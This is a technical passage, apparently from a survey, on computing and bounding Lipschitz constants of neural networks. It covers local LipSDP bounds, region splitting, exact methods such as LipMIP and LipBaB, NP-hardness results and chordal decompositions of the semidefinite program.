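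The function $\max(x, -x) + \min(x, -x)$ shows why the sum matters. It is zero for every $x$, yet its norm-product bound is 2. The new constraint also gives 2 with $\gamma = 0$, but with $\lambda = 0$ and $\gamma = 1$ it gives the exact answer, 0, because the two entries $x$ and $-x$ always sum to zero. The same approach covers the Householder activation, which leaves vectors on one side of a plane unchanged and reflects those on the other side across it. For this activation, the preserved quantity is the part of the vector parallel to the plane.

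For networks with many kinds of layers, Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024), in *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*, measure the difference $\Delta$ after layer $k$ by a layer-specific squared length $\Delta^\top X_k\Delta$, where $X_k$ is an unknown positive definite matrix. This squared length is $\rho\|\Delta x\|^2$ at the input and the ordinary squared length of the difference at the output. Each layer then needs only an LMI ensuring that the layer does not increase the squared length. They provide such LMIs for fully connected and convolutional layers, elementwise activation functions and GroupSort, average and max pooling, residual layers, and linear state-space layers.

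Max pooling replaces each window of an image with its largest entry. The LMI for it is valid but crude, because it uses only the Lipschitz constant of max pooling and requires $X_k$ to be diagonal. This constant is 1 when the windows do not overlap but greater than 1 when they do, as in the image classifier AlexNet, because one entry can then be the largest in several windows. Splittgerber's algorithm computes exact constants for networks with max pooling and GroupSort, so one can measure on small networks how much accuracy such constraints lose.

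Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer do not cover attention, the central operation of transformer language models. Fazlyab and colleagues had already given an incremental quadratic constraint for its softmax step, with slope bounds 0 and 1 and a single multiplier for the whole vector. But attention also multiplies the softmax weights by values computed from the same input, and such products generally have finite slope bounds only if the inputs stay within a bounded region. For example, the slope of $x \cdot x$ is $2x$, which grows without limit as $x$ grows.

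## Restricting the bound to a region of inputs

LipSDP gives $f_b(x) = \mathrm{relu}(x) - \mathrm{relu}(-x)$ the bound 2 because its constraints allow both neurons to be active at once. This cannot happen between $x = 1$ and $x = 2$, where the first pre-activation, $x$, is positive and the second, $-x$, is negative. In *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization*, Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab used this kind of information to build a local version of LipSDP, called Local-LipSDP. It bounds each neuron's pre-activation over a region of inputs, finds the activation function's range of slopes within those bounds, and solves the same kind of semidefinite program with that narrower range.

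### From a pre-activation range to a slope range

Suppose neuron $i$'s pre-activation stays between $l_i$ and $u_i$ for every input in the region. Let $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ be the smallest and largest slopes of the activation function on that interval. By the mean value theorem, the activation's difference quotient between any two points of the interval also lies between $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$. The incremental quadratic constraint therefore holds with these slope bounds for any two inputs in the region.

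The slope of tanh at $z$ is $1 - \tanh^2 z$, which is 1 at zero and decreases as $z$ moves away from zero. On $[1, 2]$ the largest slope is $1 - \tanh^2 1 = 0.420$ and the smallest is $1 - \tanh^2 2 = 0.071$. On $[-1, 2]$ the smallest slope is still 0.071, but the largest is 1 because the interval contains zero. A ReLU has slope 1 if its input range lies above zero and 0 if the range lies below. If the range has zero inside it, the slope is known only to lie between 0 and 1.

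*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* defines the slope bounds as the smallest and largest elements of the subdifferential (the set of slopes at a point) over the whole interval, which also covers activation functions with kinks. This general definition is better to implement than the formulas the paper then gives for particular activation functions. Wherever the interval lies, the formulas for ReLU and leaky ReLU return the full slope range, and the sigmoid formula returns 0.25 as the largest slope. These values are valid but don't use the local information.

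The printed formulas for tanh and ELU are unsafe. The tanh formula uses only the endpoints, so on $[-1, 2]$ it gives a largest slope of 0.420 instead of 1. The ELU formula, with parameter 1, gives slope 1 on every interval, although the slope at $-1$ is about 0.37. The paper's algorithm refers to the general definition, so these errors may not have affected its results.

With one slope range per neuron, the LMI for one hidden layer becomes

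$$\begin{bmatrix} -\rho I - 2\,W^{0\top}D_\alpha T D_\beta W^0 & W^{0\top}(D_\alpha + D_\beta)\,T \\ T\,(D_\alpha + D_\beta)\,W^0 & W^{1\top}W^1 - 2T \end{bmatrix} \preceq 0,$$

where $D_\alpha$ and $D_\beta$ are diagonal matrices that hold the $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$. It has the same size and the same unknowns as the global version.

Restricting the inputs makes the bound exact for both toy networks. For $f_b$ on $[1, 2]$, the slopes are 1 and 0, so the output changes by $\Delta x$ and the bound is 1. For $f_a(x) = \mathrm{relu}(x) - \mathrm{relu}(x - 1)$ on $[2, 3]$, the pre-activations lie in $[2, 3]$ and $[1, 2]$, so both slopes are 1, the two changes cancel, and the bound is 0.

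However, a solver only approaches these values as the multipliers grow. For a neuron with fixed slope $s$, the constraint is $-(\Delta a - s\,\Delta z)^2 \ge 0$, which forces $\Delta a = s\,\Delta z$, but the LMI only penalises deviations from this equation in proportion to the multiplier. If both neurons of $f_b$ have multiplier $\lambda$, the program gives $\rho = \lambda/(\lambda - 1)$ on $[1, 2]$, so the bound $\sqrt{\rho}$ is 1.049 for $\lambda = 11$ and 1.005 for $\lambda = 100$. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* warns that solvers can push such multipliers to extreme values and become numerically unstable. Inserting the known slope directly and removing the neuron from the program is safer and makes the program smaller.

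If the interval contains zero in its interior, the bound for $f_b$ is 2 again, however short the interval is. For a ReLU network, shrinking the region tightens the bound only when some neuron's input range no longer contains the kink. With a smooth activation function, every slope range narrows as the region shrinks, and the bound approaches the norm of the Jacobian at the region's centre.

### Why narrower slopes do not hurt

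*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* states a theorem that the optimal bound cannot increase if every neuron's new slope range lies inside its old one. This justifies the effort of finding narrow ranges. The result isn't quite obvious, because changing the slope ranges changes the matrix in the LMI, and multipliers that satisfied the old condition may violate the new one.

Take a neuron whose slope range shrinks from $[0, 1]$ to $[0.5, 1]$. The expressions in the old and new constraints are

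$$q = \Delta a\,(\Delta z - \Delta a), \qquad q' = (\Delta a - 0.5\,\Delta z)(\Delta z - \Delta a).$$

The LMI must also hold for pairs that the neuron can never produce, such as $\Delta z = 1$ and $\Delta a = 1.5$, where $q = -0.75$ but $q' = -0.5$. With the same multiplier, the new constraint therefore subtracts less at this point, and the LMI may fail. The printed proof keeps the multiplier fixed and overlooks this case, but doubling the multiplier repairs the argument:

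$$q - 2q' = (\Delta z - \Delta a)^2 \ge 0.$$

Replacing $q$ with $2q'$ never increases the left-hand side of the condition, so any $\rho$ that satisfied it before still does. For other ranges, the same argument holds if the multiplier is scaled by the ratio of the old width to the new width. When the new width is zero, the multiplier has to go to infinity, as it did for $f_b$.

The repair needs a separate multiplier for every neuron. With one multiplier per layer, narrower slope ranges can make the bound worse. For example, suppose a network has one input, one output and two neurons, with incoming weights 1 and 10 and outgoing weights 1 and 0.1. If both slope ranges are $[0, 1]$, LipSDP-Layer gives 6.05. Narrowing the first neuron's range to $[0.5, 1]$ raises the result to 6.28. Both numbers are valid bounds, so one can keep the smaller.

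### Computing the pre-activation ranges

The slope ranges can only be as good as the pre-activation ranges behind them. For the first layer these are easy to find. If the inputs form a box with centre $c$ and half-widths $r$, the pre-activations lie in

$$W^0c + b^0 \pm |W^0|\,r,$$

where $|W^0|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. This range is exact for each neuron, because some corner of the box reaches each end.

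Exact ranges for deeper layers are too expensive to compute, so Local-LipSDP encloses them in boxes, one layer at a time. Given the range $[l, u]$ of a neuron's pre-activation $z$, it chooses two straight lines that enclose the activation function there:

$$\underline{s}\,z + \underline{q} \;\le\; \phi(z) \;\le\; \overline{s}\,z + \overline{q} \qquad \text{for } l \le z \le u.$$

For a ReLU with $l < 0 < u$, the upper line can be the chord from $(l, 0)$ to $(u, u)$, which is $u(z - l)/(u - l)$. The lower line can be $sz$ for any $s$ between 0 and 1.

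A pre-activation in the next layer is a weighted sum of these neurons' outputs plus a bias. To bound it from below, the algorithm uses the lower line for every neuron with a positive weight and the upper line for every neuron with a negative weight. This gives a linear function of the previous pre-activations, which takes its minimum over their box at a corner and can be minimized with a short formula. The upper bound is computed the same way with the lines exchanged. The lower and upper bounds form the box for the next layer, and the procedure repeats.

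Suppose the next layer contains the pre-activation $\mathrm{relu}(x) + \mathrm{relu}(-x) = |x|$, and $x$ runs from $-1$ to 1. The true range is $[0, 1]$. Both first-layer pre-activations, $z_1 = x$ and $z_2 = -x$, have the range $[-1, 1]$, so the sum of the upper lines is

$$\frac{z_1 + 1}{2} + \frac{z_2 + 1}{2}.$$

The algorithm maximises this over the box at $z_1 = z_2 = 1$ and returns 2. The network never reaches that corner because $z_2 = -z_1$. Substituting $z_1 = x$ and $z_2 = -x$ before maximising gives the exact answer, 1.

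When the activation function $\phi$ is increasing, the lines have no advantage if every layer starts from a fresh box. Interval arithmetic applies $\phi$ to both ends of a range $[l, u]$ and obtains $[\phi(l), \phi(u)]$. A line above $\phi$ is at least $\phi(u)$ at $u$, and a line below $\phi$ is at most $\phi(l)$ at $l$, so the lines never give a smaller box. They help when one substitutes them through several layers back to the input before taking the maximum, as in the last example.

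Because boxes ignore such correlations between neurons, their excess width can grow with depth. Take layers of two neurons with the weight matrix

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{bmatrix}$$

and biases large enough to keep every ReLU active. Applying this matrix twice gives the identity, so after every two layers the true ranges are as wide as the input box. Interval arithmetic instead doubles the width every two layers, and its ranges are 32 times too wide by the tenth. With smaller biases, such boxes would soon reach below zero, and the program would treat neurons as undetermined that are really always active.

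*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* derives its ranges from Lipschitz bounds instead. For a ball of inputs, each pre-activation differs from its value at the centre by at most the radius times a Lipschitz bound. In the two-neuron example these bounds are all 1, and the ranges are at most $\sqrt 2$ times too wide at any depth, because the square of inputs is enclosed in a disc. For a box in $n$ dimensions the factor becomes $\sqrt n$, so neither approach is better in every case.

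Pre-activation ranges can also tighten the norm-product bound without a semidefinite program. For every ReLU that is inactive on the whole region, Huang and colleagues delete its row and column from the neighbouring weight matrices, then multiply the norms of the reduced matrices. The result is never looser than the full product. For $f_b$ on $[1, 2]$, one neuron remains and the bound is the exact value, 1. For $f_a$ on $[2, 3]$, both neurons are active, so neither is removed and the bound stays at 2, whereas Local-LipSDP gives 0.

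They wanted a bound fast enough to compute during training, and in 2021 they considered semidefinite local bounds practical only for small networks that were already trained. They obtained the ranges by interval arithmetic, which they say can be quite loose for general networks, so they trained the network to have tight ranges. They also replaced ReLU with a version that is constant above a learned threshold, so that a neuron can be removed if its input stays below zero or above the threshold. With threshold 1, this is the function $f_a$. After training, they could remove more than 45% of rows and columns.

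### How much a local bound gains

Hashemi and colleagues tested Local-LipSDP on a classifier for handwritten digits, a ReLU network with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 100, 50 and 50 neurons, and 10 outputs. They had trained it to withstand changes of up to 0.05 per pixel. For the image they analysed, the margin divided by $\sqrt 2$ was 11.1427, so a Lipschitz bound $L$ gives a certified radius of $11.1427/L$. Dividing by $\sqrt{784} = 28$ converts this to a certified change per pixel:

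$$\varepsilon = \frac{11.1427}{28\,L}.$$

The global bound was 14.3764, which gives $\varepsilon = 0.0277$.

The local bound depends on the region's size $\varepsilon$, because a larger region has wider slope ranges. Bisection found that the region's size equals the certified change at $\varepsilon = 0.0589$, where the local bound is 6.7529. Using the local bound more than doubled the certified change, from about 7 to about 15 grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps.

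The factor 28 from the norm conversion may make both certificates smaller than necessary. For example, if the gradient of the margin is spread evenly over only 100 pixels, the correct factor is 10. A method that works directly with the $\ell_\infty$ norm could then certify a change up to 2.8 times as large.

This result is for one image and one network, and the robust training may have made it a favourable case. The local bound also takes more computation, because it needs a new semidefinite program for each image and each step of the bisection, whereas a single global bound applies to every image.

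The gain from restricting the region disappears when the region is large. Hashemi and colleagues generated random tanh networks of several widths and depths, ten for each size, and computed the ratio of the local bound to the global bound on boxes around the origin. The ratio approached 1 as the boxes grew. Wide pre-activation ranges contain both the steep middle of tanh and its flat ends, so the slope ranges approach $[0, 1]$ and the local program turns into the global one. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* therefore recommends global methods that take less computation for large regions.

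On a random tanh network with 20 inputs, two hidden layers of 20 neurons and one output, Local-LipSDP gave tighter bounds than LiPopt, a local method that relaxes a polynomial optimisation problem and requires a single output. On a random ReLU network with two inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons and two outputs, it gave tighter bounds than FastLip, which propagates interval bounds, and LipLP, a linear relaxation. Jordan and Dimakis's LipMIP computed the exact constant for this network by mixed-integer optimisation. The networks were small because the competing methods could not handle larger ones, so the comparison does not show how the ranking changes with size. Random sampling and CLEVER also did well on the ReLU network, probably because two input dimensions are easy to cover with samples.

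### Splitting the region

The bound can be loose even when the pre-activation ranges are exact, because the program still treats the neurons' slopes as independent. For $\tanh(x) - \tanh(x - 1)$ on $[2, 3]$, the first neuron's slope ranges from 0.010 to 0.071 and the second's from 0.071 to 0.420. The program therefore allows a combined slope of $0.010 - 0.420 = -0.410$, which gives a bound of 0.410. But the first neuron reaches its smallest slope at $x = 3$ and the second reaches its largest at $x = 2$, so the true constant is smaller, at 0.349.

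The remedy is to split the region into pieces, bound the Lipschitz constant on each and keep the largest result. This is valid if the region is convex and the pieces cover it, because the straight segment between two inputs then passes through pieces on which one of the bounds holds. The results for the tanh example are:

| Equal pieces of $[2, 3]$ | Largest bound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.410 |
| 2 | 0.393 |
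| 4 | 0.377 |
| 10 | 0.362 |
| true constant | 0.349 |

Splitting the region into pieces never worsens the bound if each piece's pre-activation ranges lie inside those of the whole region, by the theorem on narrower slopes. Intersecting each piece's ranges with those of the whole region always ensures this.

For ReLU networks, where the region is cut matters more than how many pieces it is cut into. Cutting $[-1, 1]$ at zero fixes both slopes of $f_b$ on each half and lowers the bound from 2 to 1. Cutting at 0.1 leaves the bound at 2, since zero is still inside the left piece.

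Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Tightened Convex Relaxations for Neural Network Robustness Certification*, worked out where to cut. They studied a related problem, bounding a ReLU network's output by linear programming, and proved most of their results for a single layer. Their relaxation lets a neuron's output lie anywhere between the ReLU and the chord above it. The gap between the two is largest at $z = 0$, where it is

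$$\frac{u\,|l|}{u + |l|}.$$

They multiply this gap by the neuron's weight in the quantity to be maximised, counting negative weights as zero. They then pick the neuron with the largest product and cut the region where its pre-activation changes sign. That neuron is exactly linear on each side of the cut, so its error disappears. The rule minimises an upper bound on the remaining error, so another cut could do better in a particular case.

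They tried this on a small network that classifies iris flowers from four measurements. The linear program certified all ten flowers tested with the best cut, and none without a cut or with a cut along either of the other two neurons. Solving two linear programs took 0.48 seconds instead of 0.26. The rule is only a plausible guide for Lipschitz bounds, because their error comes from slopes, not the height of the chord.

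Anderson and colleagues also proved that the error goes to zero as the pieces shrink, but this takes far too many pieces when the input has many dimensions. Halving a box along each of its $n$ axes gives $2^n$ pieces, which is four for a controller with two inputs and about $10^{236}$ for an image with 784 pixels.

Cutting along neurons avoids this dependence on the input dimension, and for a single layer of $n$ neurons, $2^n$ pieces suffice for an exact answer. With few inputs, most of these pieces are empty. For example, 100 first-layer neurons have $2^{100}$ combinations of active and inactive states, but with two inputs they divide the plane into at most 5,051 pieces. With 784 inputs, all $2^{100}$ combinations can occur. In a small region, only neurons whose pre-activation range contains zero need a cut, so 20 such neurons in the first layer give at most about a million pieces, whatever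 the number of inputs.

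## Exact methods and why they stop at small networks

Splitting a region along its neurons' activation boundaries until every ReLU is either active or inactive on each piece gives the exact Lipschitz constant over the region. The network is then linear on each piece, and its Lipschitz constant there is the norm of one matrix. The number of pieces limits the size of network this method can handle.

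An activation pattern assigns each hidden neuron a 1 if its pre-activation is positive and a 0 if it is negative. All inputs with the same pattern share the Jacobian

$$J = W^\ell D^{\ell-1} W^{\ell-1} \cdots D^0 W^0,$$

where each $D^k$ is a diagonal matrix with one layer's zeros and ones on its diagonal. On an open convex region, the local Lipschitz constant is the largest norm of $J$ among the patterns that occur there. A network with $n$ hidden neurons has $2^n$ patterns, about $10^{18}$ for 60 neurons, and an algorithm also has to find out which of them occur. In $f_b(x) = \mathrm{relu}(x) - \mathrm{relu}(-x)$, for example, the two neurons are never active together.

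### Why the problem is hard

Jordan and Dimakis report that Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing the global Euclidean Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network with one output is NP-hard. Sbihi, Jan and Couellan (2024), in *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem*, add that this holds even with a single hidden layer. A large number of candidates would not be enough to show that the problem is hard, because linear programs can have exponentially many corners and solvers still find the best one quickly.

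Max-Cut, a classic NP-hard problem, reduces to computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Any connected graph can be turned into a network with one input per edge, one ReLU neuron per vertex, and no biases. Each edge's input enters the neuron at one end of the edge with weight 1 and the neuron at the other end with weight $-1$, and the network's output is the sum of the neurons' outputs. The gradient is the sum of the active neurons' weight vectors, so its entry for an edge is 1 or $-1$ if exactly one end of the edge is active, and 0 otherwise. Its squared length is therefore the number of edges between active and inactive vertices. Every division of the vertices into two nonempty groups occurs for some input, so the squared Lipschitz constant is the largest number of edges that a division can cut, which is the size of the graph's maximum cut.

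For a triangle, the best division cuts two of the three edges, so the constant is $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$. This network is a scaled copy of the earlier example with three weight vectors at 120 degrees, and LipSDP gives an upper bound of 1.5 on its constant.

Approximating the constant can be hard too. Jordan and Dimakis proved this for ReLU networks with one output and input changes measured in $\ell_1$ or $\ell_\infty$, assuming the exponential time hypothesis (that no algorithm solves the satisfiability problem 3SAT in subexponential time). Under this assumption, for every $c > 0$, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor $d^{1-c}$ of the true constant for networks with $d$ inputs.

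Their proof also starts from a graph, now with one input per vertex. The neuron for a vertex switches on only if that vertex's input is close to 1 and the inputs of all its neighbours are close to $-1$, so the neurons for two neighbouring vertices are never on together. Each active neuron adds 1 to the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient, so the largest norm is the size of the largest set of vertices with no edges between them. This number is hard to approximate. The theorem does not cover the Euclidean norm.

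*APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) reduces MAX-2SAT, the problem of satisfying as many two-variable conditions as possible, to computing the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network with a single input, for which all the usual norms are equal. The main theorem shows that when a quadratic program's solution depends on even one parameter, the solution's Lipschitz constant is NP-hard to compute and hard to approximate to within some fixed factor.

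With a single input, only depth can make the problem hard. A layer of $w$ neurons adds at most $w$ kinks to each linear piece, so $\ell$ hidden layers produce at most $(w+1)^\ell$ pieces. Three layers of 20 neurons produce at most 9,261 pieces, far fewer than the $10^{18}$ patterns, but this bound grows exponentially with $\ell$.

All these proofs use specially constructed networks, so they don't rule out a fast exact answer for a particular trained network.

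### LipMIP

Jordan and Dimakis's own algorithm, LipMIP, leaves the search over patterns to a mixed-integer solver, which handles linear programs where some variables must be whole numbers. It first computes a range $[l, u]$ for every pre-activation. A neuron is undecided if its range has zero inside it, and each undecided neuron gets a variable $a$ that must be 0 or 1. Two inequalities tie $a$ to the pre-activation $z$:

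$$l\,(1-a) \le z \le u\,a.$$

If $a = 1$, then $z$ cannot be negative, and if $a = 0$, it cannot be positive. (The paper's appendix prints a faulty version. For $l = -1$ and $u = 2$ it excludes $z = 1.5$, so a program built on it could miss the true maximum and return an unsafe value.)

The rest of the program follows the chain rule from the output back to the input. At each neuron, the chain rule multiplies an entry $v$ of the gradient by $a$. That product is not linear, but if $v$ lies between known numbers $p$ and $q$, four linear inequalities force $y = av$:

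$$v - q(1-a) \le y \le v - p(1-a), \qquad p\,a \le y \le q\,a.$$

They give $y = v$ for $a = 1$ and $y = 0$ for $a = 0$. The solver then maximises the dual norm of the gradient at the input. This again takes only linear inequalities and zero-one variables for $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$, but the Euclidean norm cannot be encoded this way.

As an example, take $\mathrm{relu}(x - 0.1) - \mathrm{relu}(-x - 0.1)$ for $x$ between $-1$ and 1. Its slope is $a_1 + a_2$, and both pre-activations have the range $[-1.1, 0.9]$. The constraints include

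$$-1.1\,(1 - a_1) \le x - 0.1, \qquad -1.1\,(1 - a_2) \le -x - 0.1.$$

Adding them gives $a_1 + a_2 \le 1.82$. Since $a_1$ and $a_2$ are whole numbers, their sum is at most 1, which is the true constant. LipLP, the linear program that lets $a_1$ and $a_2$ take any value between 0 and 1, returns 1.82.

For $f_b$ itself, LipMIP returns 2, which is wrong. At $x = 0$ both pre-activations are zero, and the constraints let both neurons count as active. Jordan and Dimakis exclude such cases by requiring general position, which means, among other things, that no input sets more pre-activations to zero than the network has inputs. Almost all networks satisfy this, but the Lipschitz constant of a network close to an exception is sensitive to tiny changes in the network. The true constant is 2 if both biases of $f_b$ are 0.001 and 1 if both are $-0.001$.

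Stopping the solver early still gives a valid bound, because the solver keeps an upper bound that covers all the cases it has not yet settled. In tests on random networks with 16 inputs and two hidden layers of 16 neurons, a full run took 363 seconds on average. Stopping when the gap between the solver's upper and lower bounds reached 100% took 133 seconds and gave a bound 92% too high. Stopping at a gap of 10% took 356 seconds, almost as long as the full run. On networks trained on synthetic data, a full run took 60 seconds, stopping at a 100% gap took 15, and stopping at a 10% gap took 51.

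Run times vary widely. For networks with 60 hidden neurons that classify handwritten 1s and 7s, LipMIP took 69 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 70 seconds, on boxes that allow each pixel to change by up to 0.1.

### Branch and bound

*LipBaB* (Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan, 2021) searches the activation patterns with an algorithm that works for every $p$-norm, including the Euclidean norm. It assigns each undecided neuron the slope interval $[0, 1]$ and multiplies the layers together in interval arithmetic to get an interval for each entry of the Jacobian. Replacing each interval by its largest absolute value gives a matrix whose norm is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

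LipBaB then repeatedly splits the piece of the region with the largest bound. It goes to the first layer with an undecided neuron and cuts where that neuron's pre-activation is zero. The cut is flat because all earlier layers are already linear on the piece. Linear programs check which sides of the cut contain inputs and whether any other neurons are now decided. Once the piece with the largest bound has no undecided neurons, its bound is the exact constant for the whole region. If the region contains $r$ linear pieces, the search creates at most $2r - 1$ subproblems.

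For $f_b$ between $-1$ and 1, a single cut at $x = 0$ is enough. LipBaB uses strict inequalities, which exclude the kink, so in exact arithmetic it returns the correct value, 1. In practice, the linear programming solver has a tolerance of $10^{-7}$, and Bhowmick and colleagues warn that it may in rare cases accept a pattern that does not occur, which can make the result too large.

They tested LipBaB on the box $[0,1]^4$ for a classifier of iris flowers and on $[0, 0.1]^{10}$ for three networks trained on synthetic data. The Euclidean results are:

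| Layer sizes | Hidden neurons | First bound | Exact constant | Ratio | Time to exact value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 5, 3 | 10 | 8.81 | 6.77 | 1.30 | 0.09 s |
| 10, 15, 10, 3 | 25 | 13.02 | 9.53 | 1.37 | 0.28 s |
| 10, 20, 15, 10, 3 | 45 | 101.94 | 40.06 | 2.54 | 3.35 s |
| 10, 30, 30, 30, 3 | 90 | 139.81 | 19.46 | 7.18 | 78.9 s |

LipBaB also gives a valid bound if stopped early. On the largest network, it took 19 seconds to guarantee a bound within a factor of 2 of the true constant. That bound was 30.7, which is 58% too high.

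Splittgerber's ExLipBaB, which extends this algorithm to other piecewise linear activation functions, reproduced the published LipBaB constants to more than ten decimal places. Computing global constants took much longer. A ReLU network with 11 inputs and 24 hidden neurons, trained on wine quality data, took 37 seconds. With 48 hidden neurons, the computation had not finished after 12 hours. A network with 13 inputs and 44 hidden neurons took almost 11 hours, whereas LipBaB had handled 90 neurons in 79 seconds on a small input box.

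Splittgerber also tried to speed up the search by first computing gradients at five million points to get a good lower bound. This saved memory on one network but did not reduce the number of iterations. The algorithm always splits the piece with the largest upper bound, so it never reaches the pieces that a better lower bound would discard.

### A quadratic program for the Euclidean norm

Sbihi and colleagues instead extend the mixed-integer program to quadratic constraints, which allows the Euclidean norm. Their program passes two vectors through the network, an input $x^0$ and a direction $y^0$ of length at most 1. Both use the same zero-one vectors $\sigma^k$:

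$$x^{k+1} = \sigma^k \odot (W^k x^k + b^k), \qquad y^{k+1} = \sigma^k \odot (W^k y^k),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The program maximises $\|W^\ell y^\ell\|^2$, the squared stretch of the direction, subject to

$$(\sigma^k - \tfrac12) \odot (W^k x^k + b^k) \ge \varepsilon.$$

This last condition makes the pattern match the input. The result is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant when $\varepsilon = 0$ and a lower bound when $\varepsilon > 0$. For networks in general position, the upper bound is exact, and so is the lower bound if $\varepsilon$ is small enough.

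Two of their examples show the effect of $\varepsilon$. Writing $x - 1$ as $\mathrm{relu}(x-1) - \mathrm{relu}(1-x)$ gives an upper bound of 2 and a lower bound of 1, because both pre-activations are zero at $x = 1$. For $\mathrm{relu}(x+1) - \mathrm{relu}(x-1)$, the lower bound equals the exact value, 1, for $\varepsilon$ up to 0.5. For larger $\varepsilon$ it drops to 0, because the condition then excludes every point where the function slopes.

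Sbihi and colleagues hoped that solvers could exploit the quadratic structure but ran no numerical tests, so it is unclear whether their program can handle larger networks than LipBaB can.

### Exponential and polynomial cost

| Method | Result | Norms | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipMIP | exact in general position | $\ell_1$, $\ell_\infty$ | exponential in the undecided neurons |
| LipBaB | exact | every $p$-norm | exponential in the undecided neurons |
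| Program of Sbihi and colleagues | exact in general position | $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$, $\ell_\infty$ | exponential in the undecided neurons |
| LipSDP | upper bound | $\ell_2$ | polynomial in the inputs and neurons |

In the worst case, each additional undecided neuron doubles the number of operations an exact method needs. LipSDP's matrix has one row per input and per hidden neuron, $N$ in total, and the program has one unknown per neuron plus $\rho$. Interior-point methods, the standard way to solve such programs, need at most on the order of $N^4$ operations per step if they treat all matrices as dense. The number of steps grows roughly like $\sqrt N$, so doubling $N$ multiplies the worst-case number of operations by about 23.

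The computation LipSDP requires grows polynomially with both depth and width, since a network with $\ell$ hidden layers of width $w$ has $\ell w$ hidden neurons. Some papers wrongly claim that it grows exponentially with depth.

A polynomial-time method can still need far too much time and memory. In the 2019 experiments of Fazlyab and colleagues, the running time of LipSDP-Neuron grew roughly as the number of neurons to the power 2.8. At that rate, a network with 30,000 neurons would take about five days, and a single dense 30,000-by-30,000 matrix takes up 7 gigabytes of memory.

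For very small networks, the exact method can be faster than LipSDP. Splittgerber trained small ReLU networks to reproduce the absolute value function. Computing their exact Lipschitz constants took 0.03 seconds on average, while LipSDP took 3.6 seconds.

### Small regions

The exact local Lipschitz constant is easy to compute when the region is so small that no ReLU switches between active and inactive within it, because the norm of a single Jacobian then gives the constant, however many neurons there are. If only a few neurons can switch, checking every activation pattern is still quick. In a Euclidean ball of radius $r$, a first-layer neuron cannot switch if its pre-activation at the centre is larger in absolute value than $r$ times the Euclidean norm of its weight vector.

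Splittgerber measured the effect of the region's size on a network with 11 inputs and 48 hidden neurons, which used MaxMin instead of ReLU. The boxes were centred at the origin:

| Half-width of the box | Exact constant | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.32 | 5.1 s |
| 0.2 | 3.61 | 40 s |
| 0.4 | 4.12 | 136 s |
| 1 | 4.23 | 365 s |

The largest box already gives the global constant.

If every neuron is decided, Local-LipSDP also approaches the exact value, so an exact method has no advantage in accuracy. An exact method can improve on Local-LipSDP only if some neurons are undecided, and it is practical only if there are not too many of them.

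### Exact values as a yardstick

Exact methods show how loose the bounds that are easier to compute can be, at least on small networks. In Splittgerber's tests, valid versions of LipSDP gave bounds 3%, 6% and 11% above the exact constants of three networks trained on wine quality data. On a MaxMin network that predicts abalone age, LipSDP gave 8.83, almost twice the exact constant of 4.49.

The exact values also showed that some bounds were invalid. LipSDP-Network returned 1.30 for a network whose true constant is 1.74, and 5,895 for another whose true constant is 10,802. Splittgerber calls the first value implausible and attributes it to the solver's convergence, but the invalid constraints that couple pairs of neurons are enough to explain it.

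Jordan and Dimakis used the same invalid version in their comparison, so their figures for LipSDP are not a fair measure of its looseness. They also multiplied its Euclidean bound by $\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs. This conversion is necessary for $\ell_\infty$ but not for $\ell_1$, because a Euclidean bound on a single-output network already holds for $\ell_1$ input changes. On the digit networks, they reported an $\ell_1$ result about 162 times too high, which would be 5.8 times too high without the unnecessary factor of 28.

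LipMIP has also been used to study how the true constant changes with network width and training. On networks with two inputs, widening the layers raised the constant only slightly, while the error of estimates that need less computation kept growing. Someone relying on those estimates could wrongly conclude that wide networks are much more sensitive. The true constant increased during training, and it was higher with a penalty on the squared weights than without one, although one might expect the penalty to lower it.

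Jordan and Dimakis hoped that accuracy measured on small networks would carry over to larger ones. LipBaB's first bounds give reason to doubt this, since their looseness rose from 1.3 to 7.2 as the number of hidden neurons grew from 10 to 90. When a network is too large for an exact answer, branch and bound can still provide both a lower and an upper bound.

None of these methods gives exact constants for tanh or other smooth activation functions, whose slopes take infinitely many values.

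## Solving the semidefinite program for deep and wide networks

LipSDP's matrix has one row for every input and hidden neuron. A network with 5 inputs and 24 hidden layers of 60 neurons therefore needs 1,445 rows, and a standard solver must process the whole matrix at every step. However, most of the entries are zero, and the nonzero blocks lie on the diagonal and right next to it. Most of the faster methods use this pattern, and some of them are less accurate than LipSDP as a result.

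### Cutting the matrix into overlapping pieces

Chordal-LipSDP, which Xue, Lindemann and colleagues introduced in 2022, replaces the large matrix by small ones that each cover two neighbouring layers. For two hidden layers, LipSDP's condition is equivalent to the pair

$$\begin{bmatrix} \rho I & -W^{0\top}T_1 \\ -T_1W^0 & A \end{bmatrix} \succeq 0, \qquad \begin{bmatrix} 2T_1 - A & -W^{1\top}T_2 \\ -T_2W^1 & 2T_2 - W^{2\top}W^2 \end{bmatrix} \succeq 0,$$

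where $A$ is an additional unknown symmetric matrix. The first hidden layer appears in both pieces, and $A$ determines how its diagonal block $2T_1$ is divided between them.

If both pieces are positive semidefinite, so is their sum, which is the original matrix with its sign reversed. The converse holds because the smallest $A$ that keeps the first piece positive semidefinite is $T_1W^0W^{0\top}T_1/\rho$, and with this choice the second piece is the Schur complement left after eliminating the input from that sum. The optimum is therefore the same as LipSDP's.

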